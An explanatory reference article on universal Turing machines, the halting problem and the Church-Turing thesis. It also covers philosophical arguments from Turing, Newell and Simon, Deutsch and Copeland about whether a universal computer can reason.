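# Universal computation and reasoning: what a general-purpose computer can be said to reason about

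## What a universal machine is

A universal machine is a single computing device that can do the work of any other computing device when given a description of it. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) set out the complete table of rules for one, before electronic computers existed. Every laptop, phone and server approximates a universal machine because the same hardware can play chess or calculate taxes, depending on its program.

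This mathematical fact is important in arguments about minds and machines. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude from it that a computer can, in principle, reason about anything a person can. Others hold that the reasoning belongs to the program rather than the machine, that running a program is not reasoning about anything, or that people can do things no program can do.

Turing wanted to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), not to build a theory of mind. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had described it in 1928 as the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a mechanical method that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Producing such a method would be enough to show that one exists, but to show that none exists, Turing needed a definition of "mechanical method" that covered all of them. He modelled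 it on a clerk doing sums on squared paper, whose job title in 1936 was "computer".

### A small machine, run by hand

A Turing machine is an idealised device with a finite table of rules and an unbounded tape. The tape is a row of cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one cell and is in one of finitely many internal states. The table is written as a function δ, where δ(q, σ) = (p, ρ, D) means that a machine in state q scanning σ writes ρ, moves one cell in direction D (left or right) and goes into state p. When the machine enters its final state it halts, and the contents of the tape are its output.

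*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) gives a small example machine, INVERT, that turns every 0 on the tape into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. INVERT has a working state (Q0), a final state (Q1) and three rules.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 0 | 1 | right | Q0 |
| Q0 | 1 | 0 | right | Q0 |
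| Q0 | blank | blank | right | Q1 |

Anyone can run this machine with pencil and paper. Suppose the tape holds 110 and the machine starts on the leftmost cell. In the record below, the state's name appears just before the scanned cell, and an underscore marks a blank.

| Moves made | Tape and state |
|---|---|
| 0 | `Q0 1 1 0 _` |
| 1 | `0 Q0 1 0 _` |
| 2 | `0 0 Q0 0 _` |
| 3 | `0 0 1 Q0 _` |
| 4 | `0 0 1 _ Q1` |

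The machine has halted with 001 on the tape. A string of n bits takes n + 1 moves, one for each bit and one for the blank that marks the end. INVERT halts after nine moves on 11001100, the eight-bit string that Lima and colleagues use.

Bigger machines have longer tables but work the same way. Turing showed that machines of this kind can write out the digits of π and e in order for as long as they run.

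### One machine that imitates the others

A rule table is itself a finite piece of writing, so it can go on a tape. All it takes is an encoding, a rule for writing machines and problems as strings of symbols. Lima and colleagues write each state as Q followed by a binary numeral and each symbol as S followed by a binary numeral, so that seven characters (Q, S, 0, 1, L, R and the underscore) are enough to describe a machine with any number of states. The three rules of INVERT become

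`Q0S0Q0S1R Q0S1Q0S0R Q0_Q1_R`

and the starting tape becomes `_Q0S1S1S0_`.

Turing's own encoding turned each machine into a whole number. He wrote state number i as D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C, with the blank as symbol 0. He then replaced each character with a digit. The letters A, C, D, L, R and N (which stands for no movement) became the digits 1 to 6, in that order, and the semicolon became 7. In this scheme INVERT is the string `DADCDCCRDA;DADCCDCRDA;DADDRDAA;`, or the whole number 3132322531731322325317313353117. Every machine has such a number, so one can list all machines in order and give any machine as input to another machine or to itself.

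The universal machine, U, starts with both strings on its tape: the rules of some machine M, and M's own tape with the input x on it. In the earlier example of INVERT with the input 110, U begins imitating the first move by finding the name of the state in the tape string, `Q0`, and the symbol to its right, `S1`. It searches the rule string for a rule that begins with this pair and finds `Q0S1Q0S0R`. The rest of the rule gives the next state (`Q0`), the symbol to write (`S0`) and the direction (right). U then replaces `Q0S1` in the tape string with the new symbol followed by the new state, `S0Q0`. The tape string is now `_S0Q0S1S0_`, which is INVERT's own tape after one move. A move to the left works the same way, except that U must also replace the symbol to the left of the state's name, because the name moves to the left of that symbol. U repeats the cycle until M's final state appears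 in the tape string.

With a different rule string, the same steps run a machine that adds numbers or sorts names, because nothing in the cycle refers to bits or inversion.

U has a fixed, finite table, but the machine M that it imitates may have a million states with very long names, so U cannot hold a whole name in its own internal state. Turing's solution was to have U compare names one symbol at a time, as a person might tick off the digits of two long numbers to see whether they match. His U keeps its lasting symbols on alternate cells and uses the cells between for temporary marks. It marks M's current state and symbol with one letter and a candidate rule with another, compares the two marked sequences symbol by symbol, and goes on to the next rule if they differ. Because M's description is on the tape, U's table never grows, and M can have far more states and symbols than U. A diagram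 in the textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* illustrates this.

The result fits in one line:

U(M; x) = M(x)

When a universal machine U is started on the description of any machine M followed by any input x, it gives the output that M would give on x. If M would run forever on x, so would U.

Strictly, U is universal relative to an encoding, as course slides from the University of Toronto note. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) also requires that a program be able to translate M and x into U's input, and U's final tape back into M's. Without that condition, an encoding could put a 1 in front of exactly those inputs on which M halts. A machine that only read the first symbol would then seem to solve the halting problem, which no machine can solve.

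A universal machine can be small. Yokoyama lists known universal machines with 2 states and 18 symbols, 4 states and 6 symbols, and 15 states and 2 symbols. The table for a machine with 4 states and 6 symbols has at most 24 rows. Even a reversible machine, whose computation can be run backwards because each configuration has at most one possible predecessor, can be universal with 10 states and 7 symbols. Yokoyama proved this in Lean, a computer system that checks mathematical proofs. A device can therefore be universal without having a complex design, and a simple program is still simple when it runs on a universal machine.

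### Every subject and every notation

U is not restricted to particular subjects. People can write a chess position, a tax return, a chest X-ray (as a grid of brightness values) or a geometry proof as a string of symbols. A question about any of these, if it has a definite answer, pairs one string with another: the position with the best move, or the tax return with the sum due. Such a pairing is a function from strings to strings, so a problem in medicine and a problem in geometry are the same kind of mathematical object. If any Turing machine computes the function, U can compute it too, given a description of that machine, so nobody has to build a separate machine for each subject.

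A universal machine U can compute whatever some machine can compute, but most functions have no program. Every program is a finite string, so we can number the programs one by one. The mathematician Georg Cantor showed in the 1870s that we cannot do the same for the infinite sequences of digits. Each such sequence defines a function, so there are far more functions than programs.

A similar argument covers notations. Suppose that A and B are two programming languages, each able to express every Turing machine. Since B can express every machine, it can express an interpreter for A: a program that takes any A-program p together with an input and does what p would do. Let c be the length of that interpreter. Then for every A-program p there is a B-program that does the same job, namely the interpreter followed by p, and its length is

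|p| + c

where |p| is the length of p. The constant c depends on the two languages and not on p. An interpreter for B written in A gives the same result in the other direction, with a different constant. So no universal language can express a computation that another universal language cannot, and none can be shorter than another by more than a fixed amount, however large the programs become.

The fixed amount can be many times the length of a small program. An interpreter of 100,000 characters lengthens a million-character program by a tenth, but makes a fifty-character program about two thousand times as long. Interpreters also slow computation down, since U has to search the rule string at every move it imitates. The equivalence is only about what programs can compute, so they can still differ in speed and convenience.

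Logicians discovered this equivalence before there were programming languages. In the 1930s the American logician Alonzo Church proposed two exact definitions of calculability, one based on repeated substitution in formulas (the lambda calculus) and the other on functions built step by step from simpler ones (the recursive functions). Neither definition involves a tape or a machine. In an appendix to his paper, Turing outlined a proof that his definition and the lambda calculus agree. For one direction, he described a machine that works through every formula obtainable from a given lambda formula and compares each with the formulas for the possible answers. For the other, he coded each successive state of a machine's tape as a number and showed that a lambda formula can express the step from one number to the next. Later formalisms, including register machines and the Russian mathematician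 Andrei Markov's string-rewriting algorithms, turned out to define the same functions.

All of this assumes that there is a function to compute. "Translate this novel well" does not define one, because it doesn't determine an output until somebody decides whether a good translation keeps the rhythm or the literal sense, and who will judge. For any finite list of sentences and approved translations, there is a trivial program that looks up the answer in the list. The hard part is deciding which list to use, and universality doesn't help with that. If someone does fix a standard, such as the version that a certain panel of readers would rank highest, we can ask whether any program meets it, but universality alone doesn't answer that question either.

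### The Church-Turing thesis

The agreement among so many definitions suggests that they capture an everyday idea that existed before them, that of a method that needs no thought. Logicians call this an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it by four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If carried out without error, it produces the result in finitely many steps. A person could, in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication is an effective method, and so is checking a formula of propositional logic by writing out its truth table.

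According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that an effective method can. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's rule table is itself a set of instructions that a clerk could follow by rote.

The thesis is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, since one side of it is an informal notion. Turing thought that all arguments for it were bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The agreement between definitions is limited evidence for it, and the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. The worry has a precedent in the primitive recursive functions. In the 1920s one might have hoped that they included everything calculable, until Ackermann described a plainly calculable function outside the class in 1928.

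Turing's better argument starts from the clerk. The clerk uses finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, so he can't see without counting whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. His gaze shifts by at most some fixed distance at a time, and he covers longer distances in stages. He has finitely many relevant states of mind, and what he does next depends on his state of mind and the squares in view. A Turing machine can therefore do the clerk's work, with one internal state for each state of mind and some extra ones for bookkeeping.

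Turing argued that a machine's settings can stand in for a clerk's states of mind in a calculation, even if a state of mind involves more than a setting does. He imagined a clerk who stops after every step, forgets everything, and leaves a note with just enough information for someone else to carry out the next step and write the next note. The calculation comes out the same, and the notes and the tape fully determine it, so it does not depend on anything else in the clerk's mind.

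The argument depends on its description of the clerk. The logician Kurt Gödel, who had called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt", later objected that a mind develops as it works, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Others have asked whether every elaborate structure that people draw on a page can be encoded as a one-dimensional string. These are doubts about the premises, and no one has used them to find an effective method that a Turing machine cannot carry out. Every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined in ninety years has proved computable by a Turing machine.

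The thesis concerns what a person can work out by rote. A claim about everything that a machine, or nature, could do is broader. The British logician Robin Gandy separated the two claims in 1980 and pointed out that the broader one fails for some imaginary Newtonian machines with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. The physical simulation thesis, the claim that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, to any chosen accuracy, also needs separate support from physics.

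### Questions that no program settles

A program can take another program as input and inspect it. A useful program of this kind would predict whether any given program, run on a given input, ever stops. This is the halting problem, and no program solves it for every program and input, which the standard proof shows in a few steps.

1. Suppose that there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
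2. Use H to build another program, D. Given a program p, D runs H on p with p's own text as the input. If H outputs "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D halts at once.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, then H must have output "yes", and in that case D loops. If D does not halt, then H must have output "no", and in that case D halts.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how H works or on the language it is written in.

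Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this proof, although books often cite it as the source. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) checked in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* and found that the word "halt" does not appear there either. Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he called a machine "circular" if it prints only finitely many. INVERT, which stops when it finishes its task, would be circular and so a failure by that standard.

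Turing first proved that no machine can determine from a machine's description whether that machine is circle-free, meaning that it never stops producing digits. If a machine could do this, it could be used to build another that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, tests whether each describes a circle-free machine, and for the nth success prints the nth digit of that machine's sequence. The new machine would always get to its next digit, so it would be circle-free. It would also have a description number of its own. When it reached that number, the test would succeed, and it would have to print a certain digit of its own sequence. Finding that digit would require it to have already found the same digit, so it would never print it and would be circular, which is a contradiction.

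From this Turing derived that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print the symbol 0. This is essentially the halting problem, since one can rewrite any program so that it prints a special symbol exactly when it is about to stop. He then built, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A method for deciding whether formulas are provable would therefore also decide whether machines print a 0, so the *Entscheidungsproblem* has no solution. Hamkins and Nenu find the self-referential argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis, and they think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result.

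A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers every question in it correctly. The term applies only to the class as a whole, and individual questions in it can be easy to answer. For example, a one-sentence proof shows that INVERT halts on every finite string of bits. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this. If it starts repeating itself exactly, that can also be detected eventually. The hard cases, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, are programs that neither halt nor repeat. For example, a program that searches ever larger numbers for the next pair of primes that differ by two is never in the same state twice, and if there were no further pair, watching the program run would never reveal that.

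A universal machine cannot avoid endless loops, because a language in which every program halts cannot contain its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and call the interpreter I, so that I(p, x) is the output of program p on input x, and let the outputs be numbers. Then one could also write a program E that takes x and outputs I(x, x) + 1. On its own text, E outputs I(E, E) + 1. But I(E, E) is by definition what E outputs on its own text, so that number would be one greater than itself. Yokoyama shows that a program can decide whether any reversible machine with at most two states halts from any finite starting tape, so no such machine is universal, however many symbols it has.

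The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Whether a program inverts every string of bits is therefore undecidable, as is whether it ever outputs the word *yes*. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than ten rules, or about a limited run, such as whether the program stops within a thousand moves.

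The proof is a short reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that some program G has the property and that a program which never produces anything lacks it (if it is the other way round, the same argument works for the opposite property). Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like G. The new program computes what G computes if p halts on x and produces nothing otherwise, so deciding whether it has the property would also decide whether p halts on x.

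### Finite memory

No real device has an unbounded tape. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside storage has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must repeat a state and loop forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable in principle, by running it for 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it has halted. This is useless in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with more than two thousand digits.

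Calling a physical computer "universal" idealises it. People usually mean that the device is Turing-complete, meaning that one could set it up to run any program a Turing machine can run, if it had enough memory. The Church-Turing thesis similarly idealises the clerk, who never dies, gets bored or runs out of paper. Proofs that language models (neural networks that produce text piece by piece) are universal computers also rest on idealising assumptions, as Lima and colleagues note.

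The idealisation of unlimited memory is sensible because, for most purposes, a computer's fixed memory is not what stops it. A calculation that runs out of memory may finish on the same machine with another disk, without a redesigned processor. But a universal machine can compute things in principle that a real computer cannot, and this difference matters when people move from computing to reasoning.

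### What "it can reason about X" may mean

People who say that a computer can reason about some subject X may be making any of at least three different claims. The division below is this reference's own and is not standard.

People who say that a universal machine can reason about X may mean that some program gives the right answers about X. This can be true even if nobody has found the program and no computer in the world could finish running it. In this sense, a universal machine can reason about any subject whose questions have well-defined answers that some Turing machine computes. This includes chess, which has a finite number of positions, but not the halting of arbitrary programs, which no Turing machine can decide.

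They may mean that this system, with the program, memory and time it actually has, reliably gets the answers right. Universality is very little evidence of that. A laptop without a chess program is as universal as a laptop with one, but it cannot play chess. The relevant evidence is about the particular system, and comes from tests or from a proof about the program it runs.

Or they may mean that the system's states are about X, as a thought of Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. If 0 and 1 on INVERT's tape stand for black and white dots, the machine makes a photographic negative. If they stand for votes against and votes for, it reverses every vote in a ballot. The machine follows the same three rules and makes the same moves in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether something beyond the rules, such as a connection to a camera or a ballot box,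 could make the symbols be about dots rather than votes, or the reverse.

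## The view that universality makes machine reasoning possible

If one machine can run every program, and some program answers questions as well as a person does, then reasoning doesn't require a special machine, only an ordinary computer with enough time and memory to run that program. People who have argued this way give different reasons for believing that the program exists. Turing mostly answered objections, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon pointed to programs that already worked, and David Deutsch appealed to the laws of physics.

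### Turing on clerks and machines

Turing designed his machine in 1936 to do a clerk's work. In 1948 he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Given the rules of any machine, such a man can do by hand whatever it does. The comparison holds only while he follows the rules, so it leaves open whether a computer can do what he does when he thinks without them.

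In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether any digital computer could do well at the game.

Turing's argument uses discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that turns a third of a revolution every second unless a lever holds it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Six table entries give the next position for each combination of position and lever setting, and three more show when the lamp is lit. A digital computer that stores these nine entries can work out what the wheel and lamp will do after any sequence of lever movements. The Manchester computer had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states in 1950, too many for anyone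 to write out its table, but its instructions determine the table, and another computer can follow those instructions.

An interrogator therefore could not tell a discrete-state machine from a digital computer imitating it, if the computer had enough speed and storage. Turing concluded that we can pick one digital computer and ask whether it would play the imitation game well with more storage, more speed and a suitable program, instead of asking about all imaginable machines.

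Turing's result is only that if any discrete-state machine can play the imitation game well, an ordinary computer can too. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" that any such machine can. He also granted that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", so his result does not apply directly to brains.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon, who wrote some of the earliest artificial intelligence programs, wanted a claim about intelligence that evidence could support or refute. They stated it as the physical symbol system hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976.

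A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions. It also contains processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. The system must be capable of designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For instance, a memory address designates whatever the computer has stored there. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

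The hypothesis is that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. Its intelligence would have the same scope as that seen in human action, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

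Physical symbol systems are universal machines, so the physical symbol system hypothesis implies that a universal computer can be intelligent. Newell and Simon pointed out that the hypothesis goes well beyond the familiar argument that a universal machine can carry out any specified computation. They called it "an empirical generalization and not a theorem" and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gives researchers a kind of cause to look for.

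Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs. Early chess programs counted as successes if they made legal moves with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs scheduled work, interpreted visual scenes or handled some natural language. The evidence for necessity came mainly from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that modelled the steps. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to work across subjects, came from these records. Newell and Simon added that no rival theory was nearly as specific.

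In 1976 this was thin support for a claim about *general* intelligence, since most of the programs handled one kind of task each, and there may have been no rival theory only because psychology was young. But whether a universal machine can reason depends only on the sufficiency claim. Even if brains turned out to work without symbols, a computer might still be intelligent, and a working program would be direct evidence of sufficiency.

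### Deutsch's argument from physics

Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, offered a more general reason. Turing had written of functions that "would naturally be regarded as computable", and Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed reading this as "computable in nature". His principle is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell it apart from the system, even statistically. A computer works by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part, and follows a rule that someone could write down.

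Deutsch regarded this as a claim about the world, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it directly, because nobody could try all of the infinitely many programs that might simulate a given system. But if a physical theory that contradicted the principle passed its own tests, scientists would have to give the principle up. He saw no logical reason why nature should be limited to what algorithms can compute. He wrote that even mental arithmetic is possible only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit objects that add and multiply.

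In a 2012 essay he applied the idea to minds. In the version on the Oxford Martin School website, he wrote that artificial general intelligence, a program with all the cognitive abilities of a person, "must be possible", because some program can emulate in arbitrarily fine detail anything that the laws of physics require an object to do, and a brain is a physical object.

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

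1. A person's reasoning is something that a finite physical system does. The system is the brain, together with the body and as much of the surroundings as matter.
2. A universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a person answering a question gives answers as good as that person's.
4. So there is a program that makes a universal machine answer as well as a person on any subject that a person can reason about.

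The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only the answers a simulated person would give. Whether the simulated person would also understand the questions, or have a mind at all, is a separate dispute.

### Is reasoning wholly physical?

Anyone who thinks an immaterial soul does the reasoning will reject the argument at the start. Turing tried to weaken this conviction by comparing the mind to an onion. Each time we explain one of the mind's operations mechanically, we peel it off like a skin, until we reach either the "real" mind or a skin with nothing in it. He described this comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than as an argument.

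Turing was more worried about telepathy. He thought that the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming", and that if it were real, the idea that bodies obey the known laws of physics would be one of the first we would have to give up. To keep telepathy from affecting the game, he proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". The evidence has not held up, because other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the effects. But Turing was right that the argument relies on physics being complete enough to cover a thinking person.

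People also reason with notebooks, instruments and colleagues, so a brain alone may be too small a system to simulate. This only slightly weakens the argument, because adding a library and a research team makes the simulation larger but leaves the system finite.

### The Church-Turing fallacy

The premise that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system is called the physical simulation thesis, and people often defend it by citing the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher John Searle did so in 1992, although he denies that running a program is enough to have a mind. He reasoned that a digital computer can simulate anything that one can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, so it "follows trivially" that a computer can simulate the brain's operations.

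The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church-Turing thesis, objects that it is the wrong thesis for this argument. Turing argued for it from the limits of what a clerk can see and remember, which are not evidence about what neurons, storms or crystals do. The thesis could be true even if a brain could, in principle, physically do something that no clerk could reproduce by following instructions.

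Copeland finds a related mistake in a 1980 paper by Newell, who took the agreement between Turing machines, lambda calculus and the other definitions as a sign that they describe the most general class of machines. But that agreement is evidence only about what can be calculated by rote, not about whether some other sort of machine could do more.

The same inference underlies many arguments for computationalism, the view that inner computations explain mental capacities. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the most prominent arguments from the Church–Turing thesis to this view and judged them unsound. He regards computationalism as an empirical hypothesis. Computationalism also differs from the simulation thesis. Computers simulate the weather, but hardly anyone concludes that the weather is computing. So the argument from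 physics can succeed even if brains do not work by computation.

Deutsch does not commit this fallacy, since he put his principle forward as a new physical claim. But he later stated it with more confidence than his original argument supported. In 1985 he argued that the principle was consistent with what physicists knew about interactions in nature. In 2012 he wrote that the universality of computation "follows from the known laws of physics". Copeland calls it an open question whether a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.

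The simulation thesis is hard to prove partly because the general rules of quantum theory allow processes that no computer could simulate. The rules require only that an isolated system evolve in a "unitary" way, which roughly means reversibly and without losing any probability. Suppose a system carries the number of a program, from a numbered list of all programs, and one extra bit. At each step, the bit flips if that program would eventually halt and otherwise stays the same. This evolution is unitary, since applying it twice restores the starting state, and it would solve the halting problem. No known force acts like this, but to prove the thesis, physicists would have to show from the forces that do exist that nothing could.

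### Continuous quantities

A Turing machine works with separate symbols, while voltages and concentrations in a brain seem to vary smoothly. Deutsch showed why this rules out perfect simulation in classical physics. The possible states of a classical system form a continuum, which has more points than there are finite strings to put on a tape, so most states have no exact description that a Turing machine could start from. Deutsch proposed replacing Turing's machine with a universal quantum computer. The usual response is to require only approximation, which is why the simulation thesis includes the words "to any chosen accuracy".

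Small errors in an approximation can grow. Turing noted that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If an error doubles at every step, each extra binary digit of accuracy at the start extends a good forecast by only one step. A simulation of a particular brain might therefore soon behave differently from that brain.

A simulation of a brain may not need to be exact in order to reason. Turing compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would print when asked for π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Similarly, a simulated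 mathematician does not need to have the same thoughts that a real mathematician would have had on a particular occasion, only thoughts of the same quality.

The same answer applies to physical randomness, if it exists. An ordinary Turing machine cannot produce truly random numbers, but Turing suggested that an observer could not normally tell a random device from one that uses the digits of π. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), holds that a mind that used a random generator would still be a mind if someone replaced the generator with a pseudo-random one.

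Approximation doesn't solve every case. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the three-dimensional wave equation, a standard equation in physics, can start from computable conditions and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature.

### Machines that would outdo Turing's

Since the 1960s, logicians and physicists have described imaginary machines that compute more than any Turing machine can. One example is the accelerating Turing machine, which performs its first operation in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. After n operations it has used 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ moments, so it finishes infinitely many operations within two moments.

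It can therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on a reserved square and then runs the program. If the program halts, the machine goes back and changes the 0 to a 1. Otherwise the 0 stays. After two moments the square holds the right answer.

An accelerating machine makes each move in half the time of the one before. If its cells are a centimetre wide and the first move takes a second, the 36th move has to be faster than light. Gandy proved in 1980 that discrete, deterministic devices can calculate only what a Turing machine can, if they meet certain conditions, including a minimum size for their parts and a maximum speed for their signals, which the accelerating machine exceeds.

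István Németi and his colleagues have proposed a computer that falls outside Gandy's conditions without breaking the known laws of physics. Gravity slows time, and general relativity allows arrangements in which a computer has unlimited time to run while a finite time passes for the person waiting for the answer. The group suggests that people might build such a computer some day. But it would need unlimited memory and would have to run forever without failing, and there is no reason to think the human brain is anything like it.

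The idea of a machine that works on exact continuous quantities is more relevant to brains. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, considers a Turing machine whose tape starts with the endless digits of two numbers that no Turing machine could generate. By adding from left to right, the machine writes out their sum, which may also be a number that no Turing machine could generate. He thinks the brain could conceivably be some machine of this kind, and that nothing now known rules this out.

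In this example the power comes from the input, since the only procedure is ordinary addition. A brain would have to obtain those endless digits and keep them intact. Neurons are noisy, and if noise changes a voltage at the sixth digit, reasoning cannot reliably depend on the sixtieth.

Deutsch argued that we could recognise a machine that could compute more than Turing's, even though we could not check all its answers. Suppose a theory predicts that a device decides the halting problem, and the device reports that a certain program never halts. Anyone can run that program on an ordinary computer, and if it halts, the theory is wrong. If the device wrongly reports that a program halts, running the program would not reveal the error, since a program that has not halted yet might still do so. But we trust calculators because we believe the physics used to design them, not because we have checked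 all their sums, and a well-tested theory could justify the same trust in such a machine.

Some physical questions are undecidable even for systems that computers may be able to simulate. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf showed that the halting problem can be encoded in the question of whether an idealised material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their models are artificial. The result doesn't contradict the simulation thesis, because a universal machine can imitate any program step by step even though no program can tell in every case whether the imitation will end. Deutsch accepts the same limit for minds. In his 2019 essay he says that the only way to find out what an artificial general intelligence will never think is to run it.

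### How much doubt remains

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer could not approximate. The usual alternative, that the brain is a quantum computer, would not help the critics. Deutsch showed that his universal quantum computer, working on whole numbers, computes exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, though it does some tasks faster. A person could simulate one with pencil and paper by multiplying very large tables of numbers. The critics would need new physics, and evolution would have to have made use of it. Roger Penrose believes that both conditions are met, mainly because of an argument from Gödel's theorem that Turing had already replied to in 1950.

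Copeland is right that this is only an absence of evidence, and that the Church-Turing thesis cannot make up for it. Still, researchers have studied nerve cells for decades and found only chemical and electrical processes that they can model with ordinary equations, so the simulation thesis is probably true of brains. Like most of what we believe about brains, this is an inference from evidence that a discovery could overturn.

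A reasoning program could exist even if the simulation thesis were false. A chess program does not simulate a grandmaster, and a program might reason well about medicine or geometry without copying anything that happens in a person's head. The argument from physics is one way to show that a reasoning program exists, and building one would be another.

### A program exists, but which one?

If the argument succeeds, it shows that at least one suitable program exists, but not what the program looks like, how long it is, how slowly it would run or how anyone might find it. Newell and Simon make a similar distinction about chess. Checkmate is a simple test for a winning position, but nobody has a procedure that produces a strategy guaranteed to reach one.

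Turing wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wanted a faster way to produce the program.

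Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try out one child-program, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but with a person's judgement in place of natural selection. Turing tried this on a small scale with rewards and punishments and taught a machine "a few things", though he did not consider the experiment a real success. Today's language models resemble his child-program in that they owe much more to training than to hand-written rules.

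In his 2012 essay, Deutsch also argued that because humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, the source of this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that programmers were missing only a single idea. But those differences show only how much evolution had to add to an ape's brain, which already sees, moves, remembers and learns, and in 2012 nobody could write a program that matched an ape's abilities.

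### Deutsch's verdict on sixty years of research

Deutsch was sure that the program existed, but he harshly criticised the search for it. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming a general intelligence than Turing would have been. He blamed philosophy, arguing that researchers did not understand how people create knowledge. He thinks, following Karl Popper, that people do this by guessing explanations and criticising them. In 2019 he added that the method of training a program to meet a testable objective "will have to be dropped".

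The field did the opposite. Developers trained neural networks on a testable objective, predicting the next piece of text, and then trained them further with rewards. By late 2026 the resulting systems often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The 2012 verdict is now out of date, at least as a forecast of where such methods could lead.

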